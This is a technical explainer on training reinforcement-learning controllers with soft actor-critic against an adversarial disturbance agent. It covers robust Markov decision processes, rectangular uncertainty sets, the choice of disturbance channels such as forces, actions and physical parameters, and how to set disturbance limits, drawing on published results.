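# Soft actor-critic with an adversarial disturbance agent: training a controller against worst-case model error

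## Soft actor-critic, model error and the worst-case objective

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Trial and error on a physical machine is slow and can break it, so engineers often train the controller in a simulator. No simulator matches its machine exactly, and a controller that does well in the simulator can fail on the machine. One remedy is to train the controller together with a second program, the adversary, which disturbs the simulated system as harmfully as it can within limits set by the designer. Many recent versions train the controller with an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).

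Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reported an example of this failure in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained walking controllers for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure of seven rigid links that moves in a vertical plane. Training used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm of the time, and the simulator's default friction. The best controller scored about 5,400. When they changed the friction coefficient without retraining the controllers, the average reward fell significantly, and the same happened with simulated hopping and running bodies. The training objective included only one friction value, so it did not favour gaits that would also work at others.

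### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P$, which give the distribution of the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine that distribution. For Walker2D, the state is a list of 17 joint angles and velocities, and $P$ is the physics. $P$ is also called the dynamics.

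A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state; here it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The return of a policy is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the process stops at each step. The difficulty is that the return depends on both $\pi$ and $P$, but ordinary training holds $P$ fixed and improves only $\pi$.

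The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\right],\qquad s'\sim P(s,a),\; a'\sim\pi(s')$$

which replaces a sum over the whole future with a relation between one step and the next. A network that estimates Q-values is a critic.

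### How soft actor-critic learns

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the algorithm, and a larger group revised it within the year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). SAC maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

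The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over actions in a given state. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward the algorithm trades for a unit of entropy, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The entropy bonus makes the policy explore and keeps it choosing among several actions of nearly equal value, where a policy trained only on reward would settle on one. With an infinite horizon, a discount factor keeps the sum of rewards and entropy bonuses finite.

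Training alternates between collecting data and updating networks. To collect data, the program samples an action from the current policy, runs the simulator one step, and stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$. To update the networks, it draws random batches from the buffer, and it can use each transition many times, whereas TRPO needs new samples for nearly every update.

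The critic update comes next. For each transition in the batch the program computes a target, the soft Bellman target:

$$y=r+\gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')\right),\qquad a'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|s')$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the policy network. The target is the Bellman equation with the entropy bonus added to the value of the next state. The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy and not from the buffer, so data from an older policy can still teach the value of the present one. Each of two critics, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then moves towards the target by reducing a squared error:

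$$J_Q(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\tfrac12\left(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

The barred weights $\bar\theta_i$ belong to separate copies of the two critics, which slowly follow the trained ones through the update $\bar\theta_i\leftarrow\tau\theta_i+(1-\tau)\bar\theta_i$, with $\tau$ small. Without this lag, the critics' training targets would shift as quickly as the critics themselves.

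Soft actor-critic trains two critics separately and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation. Any critic overestimates some actions and underestimates others, and policy improvement favours the actions with the highest estimates, including overestimated ones. The target then passes the inflated values on to earlier states. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a 21-dimensional humanoid with a single critic, but found that two sped up learning considerably, most of all on the harder tasks. Implementations vary, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a version in which the policy update uses the average of the critics. Both versions guard against errors in the value estimates, but not against dynamics that differ from those in the data.

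The policy network, or actor, has its own loss:

$$J_\pi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\right]$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of actions with high critic values, while the logarithm term penalizes a policy that concentrates on too few of them. The update moves the policy towards a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. To obtain a gradient, SAC computes the action as a function $a=f_\phi(\epsilon;s)$ of the state and a random noise vector $\epsilon$. The critic's gradient can then be backpropagated through the action to the policy's weights.

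What remains is the temperature. In the first version the user had to set it for each task, and a poor value could ruin the result. The revised version sets a target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ and adjusts $\alpha$ by descending

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\left[-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)-\alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\right]$$

The gradient is the current entropy minus the target, so $\alpha$ falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which implicitly assumes actions of ordinary scale. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a one-dimensional action is confined between −0.005 and 0.005. The uniform policy has the highest possible entropy, $\ln 0.01\approx-4.6$, so no policy can reach the target of −1, and the temperature grows without limit.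 An adversary trained with SAC can have the same problem, since permitting only small disturbances can make its action range this narrow.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that an exact form of the procedure converges to the best policy in its class, but the proof assumes a finite action set and values stored in a table. The support for using the procedure with neural networks and continuous actions is empirical.

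The dynamics enter the losses only through the next state $s'$ in the stored transitions. If the buffer comes from the nominal model (the simulator with no disturbance applied), the critics estimate values under that model and the actor learns from those estimates. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute some robustness to entropy maximization, having found that a four-legged robot trained on flat ground could also handle slopes and steps. But the losses contain no term for dynamics other than those that generated the buffer.

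### Where model error comes from

Model error is any difference between the dynamics used in training and those met in deployment. In the simplest kind, the equations are right but a parameter has the wrong value. Friction was the example above, and Pinto and colleagues ran the same test with mass, training at the default torso mass and evaluating at others. A related error arises when an engineer estimates $P$ from records of a real system. A finite record gives each transition probability only within a margin of error, which is widest where data are scarce.

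Unmodelled dynamics are harder to list because the equations leave them out. On the real four-legged robot, Haarnoja and colleagues found that delays and ground contacts broke the Markov assumption, so the current sensor reading was no longer enough to predict the next one. They rebuilt the state from the current and past five observations and actions. A simulator without delay would not have shown that this was necessary.

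Outside forces, such as a shove or a gust of wind, can disturb a machine even if the simulator models the machine's own physics accurately. The dynamics may also change over time, as when a floor becomes wet halfway through a task. A controller with memory can work out a constant unknown parameter from experience, but what it learns about a changing one soon goes out of date.

Pinto and colleagues proposed to treat all such errors as extra forces. High friction, for instance, acts like an extra force at the contact points that opposes the motion. If $f$ is the simulator's rule for the next state and $f_{\text{real}}$ is the true one, adding the disturbance $w=f_{\text{real}}(s,a)-f(s,a)$ corrects the simulator's prediction exactly, at least when both rules are deterministic functions of the same state. But $w$ may need to change any coordinate of the state by any amount. In practice, an adversary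 applies disturbances of limited size through a particular disturbance channel, such as a force on the feet, so it can imitate only some model errors.

### The worst-case objective

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set, the collection of dynamics that the designer considers possible. A basic example contains every $P$ whose transition probabilities each lie within some $\epsilon$ of an estimate $\hat P$; the number $\epsilon$ is then the radius of the set. A robust Markov decision process is an MDP with such a set in place of a single $P$, and its objective is

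$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of a fixed policy, which is its return under the dynamics where it performs worst. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. The minimum is taken separately for each policy, so two policies may have different worst-case dynamics.

Domain randomization trains on dynamics drawn at random from a chosen range, so it optimizes average rather than worst-case performance. Suppose one gait has a reward of 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a wet one, while another has rewards of 60 and 50. If both floors are equally likely, the first gait has the higher average (60 against 55), but the second has the better worst case (50 against 20). Neither criterion is correct in general, because optimizing the average requires a believable distribution over conditions, and the worst case is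 only meaningful if the limits on those conditions are believable.

The robust objective is computationally intractable for an arbitrary uncertainty set. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as problems grow. Efficient methods therefore have to restrict the shape of the set.

### Rectangularity

The restriction that makes the problem tractable is rectangularity. A set is sa-rectangular when the worst case may be picked separately for each state and action:

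$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the uncertainty set includes every combination of the dynamics permitted for each state-action pair. A looser condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the dynamics of different actions in the same state may be linked.

Independence allows dynamic programming, the solution of a long problem by repeated one-step calculations. Under sa-rectangularity the best worst-case Q-values satisfy a robust Bellman equation:

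$$Q(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The minimization over complete models splits into many smaller ones, each over the next-state distribution for a single state and action. Their solutions always combine into one model in $\mathcal{P}$. Each round of the calculation multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so repeating it converges to a unique solution.

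This fails when states share a parameter. Grand-Clément constructs a one-step example with two equally likely starting states and one unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1. In state A, the sensible action earns $1-p$ on average. State B offers a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth $2p-1$. The worst value of $p$ is 1 in A but 0 for the gamble in B, so no single $p$ is worst for both. A policy that gambles half the time in B can exploit this conflict to earn an expected reward of exactly 1/4 whatever $p$ is. If the set is made rectangular, $p$ may take different values in A and B. The adversary then sets it to 1 in A and 0 in B, the same policy earns −1/4, and the best available guarantee drops to 0.

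Friction has this structure. If the floor has one unknown coefficient, a rectangular set still includes models in which the ground is slippery in one posture and sticky in the next. The worst-case return over this larger set cannot be higher than over the original set, so it is still a valid guarantee for the real floor, but it may be too pessimistic, and the policy that achieves it may be too cautious. This problem cannot be avoided in general. Grand-Clément shows that, for compact sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set (after filling in all mixtures of its members) is s-rectangular.

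The pessimism is warranted when the dynamics change from step to step. If the adversary can choose the dynamics again at every step, after seeing the state, a policy without memory has the same worst case as it would under the rectangular version of the set.

In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state, and the unknown dynamics determine which one. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that flips a coin on every visit has a worst-case return of about 2.37. If the dynamics are unknown but constant, a policy that tries one action and remembers the outcome achieves about 4.29. If the adversary may switch the dynamics between visits, memory doesn't help and the coin flip is optimal. Training against an adversary that can change the dynamics between visits can therefore reduce performance when the real error is a constant that the controller could have identified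 in use.

### The game between learner and adversary

The robust Bellman equation suits problems small enough to tabulate. Even for these, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that evaluating it at each step can take too much computation to be practical. With continuous states, a program cannot list all the minimizations. The alternative is to let a second agent learn where the minimum lies.

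This turns the robust MDP into a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step both agents see the state $s$. The learner, the agent meant for deployment, picks an action $a$ from its policy $\pi$, and the adversary picks a disturbance $u$ from its own policy $\nu$. The next state depends on both choices. The learner receives $r$ and the adversary $-r$, so that whatever one gains the other loses:

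$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

Each adversary policy, combined with the simulator, gives one version of the dynamics. The uncertainty set contains all the versions that permitted disturbances can produce, and the limit on $u$ is its radius. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. If the adversary chooses $u$ independently in each state, within a fixed limit, the set is s-rectangular. If it also sees the learner's action before choosing, the set is sa-rectangular. A designer who lets the adversary apply a force at every step therefore accepts the pessimism of the rectangular set, even if the real error does not vary that freely.

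A practical advantage of the game form is that the learner and the adversary each face an ordinary MDP when the other's policy is held fixed. In the adversary's MDP, the actions are disturbances and the sign of the reward is reversed. Any standard algorithm, including SAC, can therefore train either one.

Under suitable conditions the game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own, and the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, convex compact s-rectangular uncertainty sets suffice. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Grand-Clément points out that, even in the finite problem, the return need not be both quasi-concave in the policy and quasi-convex in the dynamics, the combination that would let each agent improve steadily towards its best response. A trained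 adversary may therefore stop at a disturbance that is bad but not the worst, and the learner's return against it is then higher than its true worst-case return.

### Origins

Control engineers studied this game first, in H-infinity control, which designs a controller against the most damaging disturbance rather than a typical one. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) presents a recent learning method in this tradition. The method aims to keep the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance low, so it tolerates a large cost only when the disturbance is also large. Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in 2005, with a method that learned an actor, a "disturber" and a critic without a model of the system.

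Robust MDPs developed separately, in operations research. Satia and Lave published the first paper in 1973 and noted the resemblance to stochastic games, which Shapley had defined twenty years earlier. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, established dynamic programming for what is now called the sa-rectangular case. Later work extended the result to s-rectangular sets, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) describe in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

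Pinto and colleagues brought the disturber to deep neural networks in 2017 under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They trained learner and adversary in alternating phases, both with TRPO, and let the adversary push on chosen points of the simulated body. The resulting policies kept more of their reward than the baseline when friction or mass changed. They also claim better performance with no disturbance at all, but the evidence for this is mixed. Averaged over 50 training runs per task, RARL scored higher than the baseline on all four harder tasks. When only the best policy from each method is compared, RARL scored higher on two of them (5,854 against 5,418 for Walker2D), slightly lower on the other two and the same on the easy pendulum task. All of these tests were in simulation.

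Later work, including *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), kept the game between learner and adversary but changed the algorithm. Both papers use SAC as their base and describe it as the established choice in adversarial training. *UACER* gives the learner and adversary separate actors and separate groups of critics. *DR-SAC* (2025) instead starts from the robust MDP and builds the minimum over dynamics into SAC's value update, without an adversary.

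## Choosing what the adversary may change

In the game between learner and adversary, the next state depends on a disturbance $u$, which the designer has to define. It could be a push on a robot's torso, a change to a motor command or a different friction coefficient. This choice of disturbance channel determines which kinds of model error the uncertainty set contains.

A channel covers a real error if, for every state and action that matters, some permitted disturbance makes the simulator behave like the real machine:

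$$P(\cdot\,|\,s,a,u)=P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$$

If no permitted $u$ does this, the worst-case return does not measure how the policy performs under that error. The policy may still cope with it, but only a test can show whether it does.

### Forces on the body

Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes on chosen points of the simulated body. Leaving ground contact aside, a jointed body with positions and angles $q$ then moves according to

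$$M(q)\,\ddot q=g(q,\dot q)+A\,a+B(q)\,u$$

Here $M$ holds the masses and inertias, $g$ combines gravity and internal forces such as joint damping, and $A\,a$ is the effect of the motors. The matrix $B$ converts a push at the chosen points into its effect on each coordinate. This channel requires a simulator that can apply an outside force at every step. Physics engines usually allow this, but a model fitted to recorded data may have no input for a force.

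The channel suits shoves, gusts and external loads. It can also imitate a wrong mass, though less easily. If the real masses are $M'$ and the real gravity and internal forces are $g'$, the force that corrects the simulator is $(M-M')\ddot q+(g'-g)$. This force must act on the body part whose mass is wrong and vary with that part's acceleration, so an adversary that pushes only on the feet cannot reproduce the effect of a torso heavier than the simulated one. *Taming the Adversary*, whose adversary acts only through forces, reports that the robustness carries over to wrong masses, most clearly for an inverted double pendulum.

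The force can also come from another machine. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) uses a method based on SAC to train a robot arm to pick up a block while a second arm learns to stop it. The second arm learned to put itself between the first arm and the block, and sometimes to push away a block already in place. The first arm succeeded about 50% of the time against this opponent, compared with about 30% for an arm trained with ordinary SAC. The two training methods performed about equally well when the second arm moved at random.

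### Changes to the action

An adversary can also interfere with the learner's commands. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two ways to do this. In the noisy-action formulation, the machine executes a blend of the learner's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

$$\tilde a=(1-\rho)\,a+\rho\,\bar a$$

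In the probabilistic-action formulation, the machine executes $a$ with probability $1-\rho$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$ with probability $\rho$. In both this and the noisy-action formulation, the radius is $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\rho=0.1$, a noisy-action adversary alters every command a little, while a probabilistic-action adversary takes complete control on about one step in ten.

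Letting the adversary change the controller's commands requires the least access to the simulator. The program only has to alter each command before sending it, so the method could in principle run on a real machine. Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer supplies a single number instead of a set of models, but they concede that the approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

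They relate the probabilistic formulation to abrupt events such as a sudden push, and the noisy one to a constant force or a wrong mass. But in the equation of motion, a noisy-action adversary adds $\rho A(\bar a-a)$, so it can act only where the motors act. While a hopping robot is in the air, no joint torque can change the path of its centre of mass, but a gust of wind can. Perturbing the actions therefore models weak or inaccurate motors better than it models outside forces.

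The formulations also differ in the kind of policy they call for. Suppose an action lies between −1 and 1, the reward is the size $|\tilde a|$ of the executed action, and $\rho=0.1$. If the learner always plays 1, a noisy-action adversary answers with −1 and the reward is 0.8. If the learner instead chooses between 1 and −1 by a coin flip, and the adversary has to commit before seeing the result, the average reward is 0.9 whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best noisy-action policy may indeed have to be random. In the probabilistic formulation the value of a step is

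$$(1-\rho)\,Q(s,a)+\rho\,Q(s,\bar a)$$

The adversary's best choice of $\bar a$ does not depend on the learner's action $a$, so the learner gains nothing by randomizing its actions, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

A probabilistic-action adversary can also change the probability of any set of next states by at most $\rho$. This links the formulation to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes the close relation. The adversary's set is smaller than the full total variation set because the adversary can mix in only outcomes that some action could produce.

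Tessler and colleagues tested both formulations in the MuJoCo physics simulator with an algorithm called DDPG. They tuned the settings on a hopping robot, then evaluated the policies without an adversary on masses not used in training. Both formulations did better than plain DDPG in most tasks. The probabilistic one responded more predictably to tuning, but it did worse than the baseline on the inverted pendulum, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for a balancing task. When the training data was collected without the adversary's interference, the noisy formulation kept most of its benefit, but the probabilistic one needed the interference. DDPG learns deterministic policies, so it could not find the random policies that the noisy formulation may require. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adds an action adversary of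 adaptive strength to SAC, which learns random policies.

### A shift of the next state

A more general adversary lets the simulator compute the next state and then moves it:

$$s'=f(s,a)+u,\qquad \|u\|\le\epsilon$$

The adversary can choose the correction $w$ from the previous section, within a size limit. This covers every error that depends on the current state and action and stays within the limit, including errors whose form the designer doesn't know. It does not cover a delay, because the effect of a delay depends on past actions that the state may not contain.

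The program must be able to overwrite the state. This is easy with a fitted model that outputs the next state. In a physics engine, the program has to write new positions and velocities at every step, and the result may be physically impossible, such as a foot inside the floor or a joint beyond its range. The learner then gives up performance to guard against events that cannot occur. The limit on the adversary's changes also needs a scale for each coordinate, since a shift of 0.1 in a position in metres is not comparable to a shift of 0.1 in a speed. A related approach limits how far the whole distribution of next states may move from the nominal one, which allows the program to compute the worst case without training an adversary.

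### Physical parameters

The adversary uses the parameter channel to change numbers in the simulator's equations, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Let $\omega$ be the list of uncertain parameters and $\Omega$ the set of values the designer permits. The adversary picks $\omega$ from $\Omega$ at the start of an episode, and the dynamics are $P_\omega$ until the episode ends. This requires a simulator that exposes these parameters and can reset them between episodes.

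This channel covers errors in the listed parameters but not effects missing from the equations. Every member of the uncertainty set is physically consistent. For example, a single friction coefficient applies in all postures, which avoids the pessimism of a rectangular set, where the coefficient could differ from one posture to the next. But the robust Bellman equation relies on rectangularity, so the learner needs another way to find the worst case.

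*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called M2TD3. It is designed for cases such as mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another, or an arm that ages slowly compared with the length of an episode. M2TD3 is based on TD3, not SAC. Like SAC, TD3 learns from a replay buffer with two critics, but its policy is deterministic and it has no entropy bonus.

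M2TD3 gives the critic the uncertain parameter as an extra input. The replay buffer stores $\omega$ with each transition, and the critic's target is

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a',\omega)$$

The same $\omega$ appears on both sides of the update because it stays fixed throughout the episode. (The full algorithm adds a little noise to $a'$ and $\omega$ in the target, which smooths the critic.) The policy does not receive $\omega$, since nobody will know its value in deployment.

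With such a critic, the program can search for the worst parameter without running the simulator. It computes the average Q-value of the current policy over a batch of stored states, then updates a candidate $\hat\omega$ by gradient descent on that average while updating the policy's weights by gradient ascent. The parameter vector $\hat\omega$ replaces an adversary network. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also use the gradients of the learner's critic to choose disturbances of the dynamics, because they regard training a separate adversary as complex and unstable.

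A single candidate can get stuck at a value that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The policy then becomes robust near that value and stays weak elsewhere. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update it finds the one with the lowest average Q-value, improves the policy against it and moves only that candidate. It replaces any candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst with a random one.

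For the first 100,000 steps, new episodes use random parameters from $\Omega$. After that, the program draws parameters near the candidates, favouring those that have often been the worst, and gradually narrows the spread. Early variety matters because a critic trained on only part of $\Omega$ cannot reliably locate the worst value.

A variant, SoftM2TD3, replaces the strict minimum with a weighted average, the soft-min:

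$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q_\theta(s,\pi_\phi(s),\hat\omega_k)\right]$$

The weight $p_k$ is a running estimate of how often candidate $k$ has been the worst. Spreading the weight across candidates makes the policy update depend less on picking exactly the right one. With equal weights the update resembles domain randomization, and with all the weight on one candidate it is the same as M2TD3.

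Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo environments, with one to three uncertain parameters in each. They trained every method ten times per task and tested each policy on a grid of parameter values, with 30 episodes at each point. The lowest average on the grid served as the worst-case return. Some of the results, averaged over the ten policies, were:

| Task and uncertain parameters | TD3, default parameters | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | SoftM2TD3 |
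|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum: pole mass | 24 | 318 | 822 | 653 |
| Ant: torso and one leg mass | 1,590 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 3,920 |
| Walker: friction | 680 | 2,190 | 2,830 | 3,020 |
| Humanoid standing up: torso mass | 85,000 | 96,800 | 93,300 | 94,900 |
| Hopper: friction, narrower range | 2,840 | 3,420 | 2,880 | 2,230 |

M2TD3 had a higher mean worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, and SoftM2TD3 did on 15, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Domain randomization beat both on three tasks, including the two with deliberately narrow ranges. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little across the range, a good average nearly ensures a good worst case, and the average is easier to optimize. Domain randomization had the higher average return on 13 tasks. For the ant in the table, M2TD3 raised the worst case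 from 1,640 to 4,130 but lowered the average from 6,320 to 5,440.

On the pendulum task, the only one where the team varied the number of candidates, the worst-case return rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of around 100. On a running robot with unknown friction between 0.1 and 4.0, the worst friction value switched during training between the two ends of that range and a point near 0.5. A designer who trains only at the extremes could miss such a point.

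Most of M2TD3 carries over to SAC: the extra critic input, the stored parameters, the candidates and the soft-min. The target regains its entropy term, and the policy loss for the worst candidate $\hat\omega_k$ becomes

$$J_\pi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\theta_i}(s,a,\hat\omega_k)\right]$$

SAC's Q-values include future entropy bonuses, so the candidate with the lowest Q-value may not have the lowest return, especially at a high temperature. The results on the 19 tasks are evidence only for the TD3 version.

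Tanabe and colleagues also adapted M2TD3 to the force channel, using an adversary network that sees the state. On an inverted pendulum, a policy trained with plain TD3 scored 1,000 without disturbances but only about 30 against adversaries trained afterwards to defeat it. M2TD3 scored 1,000 without disturbances and about 830 against adversaries trained the same way. On four of the five force tasks, its worst-case performance was better than domain randomization's.

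### Fixed and changing errors

The designer also has to decide how often the adversary may change its choice. Forces, actions and next-state shifts usually vary at every step, but they can also stay fixed. For example, an adversary that picks one force at the start of an episode can imitate a steady wind. Parameters can also change during an episode.

In a critic that takes $\omega$ as input, the difference comes down to one term. If the parameter may change at every step, the target uses the worst parameter for the next step in place of the current one:

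$$Q(s,a,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\min_{\omega'\in\Omega}Q(s',a',\omega')\right]$$

This lets the adversary do things that no constant error could, such as making a robot's torso heavy while the legs lift it and light while it comes down, so that the legs do extra work at every stride. Tanabe and colleagues compared a DDPG version of their method, which assumes a constant parameter, with M3DDPG, an earlier method whose target contains this minimum. In tests with constant parameters, their version had the higher worst-case return on 17 of the 19 tasks. They attribute the gap to M3DDPG's stronger adversary making the policy too cautious.

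A middle course is to limit how often the adversary may change a physical parameter during an episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification* (Yu, Wang and Zhang, 2021) trains SAC with an adversary that must wait at least 40 steps between changes, which gives a learner with memory time to infer the new value from recent observations and actions. The adversary also stays inactive until the policy's actions have little spread, so that the learner can master the basics first. It chooses the parameter value that would most change the next observation, with a bonus for moving away from earlier values. Its choices can therefore differ from those that would lower the return most.

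Changing a parameter mid-episode also requires more access to the simulator. Yu and colleagues describe three cases. If the equations are known, the adversary can use their gradient. If the simulator can preview a step without advancing the state, the adversary tries several values and keeps the best. If neither is possible, it picks a value far from the current and previous ones.

The policies were tested on four simulated tasks, with one parameter changed in each. A version of SAC with a memory of ten steps, trained against the adversary, did best on three. On the walking task, its performance fell as the torso grew heavier, and a version trained against the same adversary but without memory did best. Random changes were also tried on two of the tasks, and they improved robustness less than the adversary's changes did.

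### What the adversary observes

An adversary that acts during an episode may observe the state alone or both the state and the learner's action. The difference is small against a deterministic policy, because the state determines the action. Tessler and colleagues could therefore use state-only adversaries with little loss, as could Tanabe and colleagues in their force experiments.

SAC's policy is random, so the state no longer reveals the action. Whether this matters depends on the error. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an air hockey task in which the learner commands a robot's acceleration. The assumed model is $\ddot q=a$, but the simulator follows

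$$\ddot q=a-\sigma\dot q+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $-\sigma\dot q$ is damping that the model leaves out. The damping depends on the velocity, which is part of the state. A state-only adversary can reproduce it exactly, provided the limit on its disturbance is large enough.

Suppose instead that the motors deliver 20% less than commanded. The error is $-0.2a$, which opposes every action. A state-only adversary chooses its disturbance without observing the action. If the policy is equally likely to push left or right in some state, a force to the left weakens a push to the right but strengthens a push to the left. The adversary cannot weaken both, so training never includes the real error. A wrong mass causes the same problem because the correcting force depends on the acceleration and hence on the action.

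The designer can let the adversary see the action, but this also makes the adversary stronger. In the coin-flip example, the learner's guaranteed reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because the adversary can now respond to each flip. This assumption is too pessimistic for a gust of wind, which does not depend on the motor command. With the parameter channel, the adversary does not need to see the action. For example, if $\omega$ is the motor's strength, the simulator applies it to whatever action the learner takes.

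All of these disturbances alter the dynamics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such changes from attacks on the sensors, which give the policy a false observation but leave the machine's response to each action unchanged. Training against one does not necessarily protect against the other. In all four of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the policy that performed best under changed parameters had trained on changed parameters and not on false observations.

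### Matching the channel to the error

For some common suspected errors, these considerations lead to the following choices:

| Suspected real error | Suitable channel | When it may change | What the adversary sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoves or gusts | Force on the exposed body parts | Every step | State |
| Steady wind or a constant pull | Force | Once per episode | Nothing |
| Wrong mass, friction or damping | Parameter | Once per episode | Nothing |
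| Floor or load that changes during use | Parameter | At intervals | State |
| Weak motors | Parameter for motor strength; otherwise noisy action | Once per episode; every step for noisy action | Nothing; state and action for noisy action |
| Occasional wrong commands | Probabilistic action | Every step | State |
| Fitted model with errors of unknown form | Next state | Every step | State and action |
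| Delay in sensing or acting | Parameter for the length of the delay, with past actions added to the state | Once per episode | Nothing |

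## Setting the size and shape of the uncertainty set

After choosing a disturbance channel, the designer has to limit the size of the disturbance. The designer should base this limit on what they know about the real system.

A cart on a level track is simple enough to work through completely. The cart has a mass of 1 kg in the nominal model, but the real one sometimes carries a load that raises its mass to as much as 1.25 kg. The learner's action $a$ is a control force of at most 5 N in either direction, and the adversary's disturbance $u$ is an extra force on the nominal cart. At 1.25 kg the real cart accelerates at $a/1.25=0.8a$, while the nominal cart accelerates at $a+u$. The two agree when

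$$u=-0.2\,a$$

The load therefore acts like an extra force that opposes the control force and is one fifth as large. The control force never exceeds 5 N, so the extra force never exceeds 1 N. The limit $|u|\le 1$ N covers the mass error, provided the adversary sees the action.

### What a wrong limit costs

Suppose the cart is rolling at 2 m/s towards the end of its track. Under full braking, the nominal cart stops in 0.40 m and the heaviest real cart in 0.50 m. An adversary with a 1 N limit can also increase the nominal cart's stopping distance to 0.50 m, so the learner trains on the correct worst-case stopping distance.

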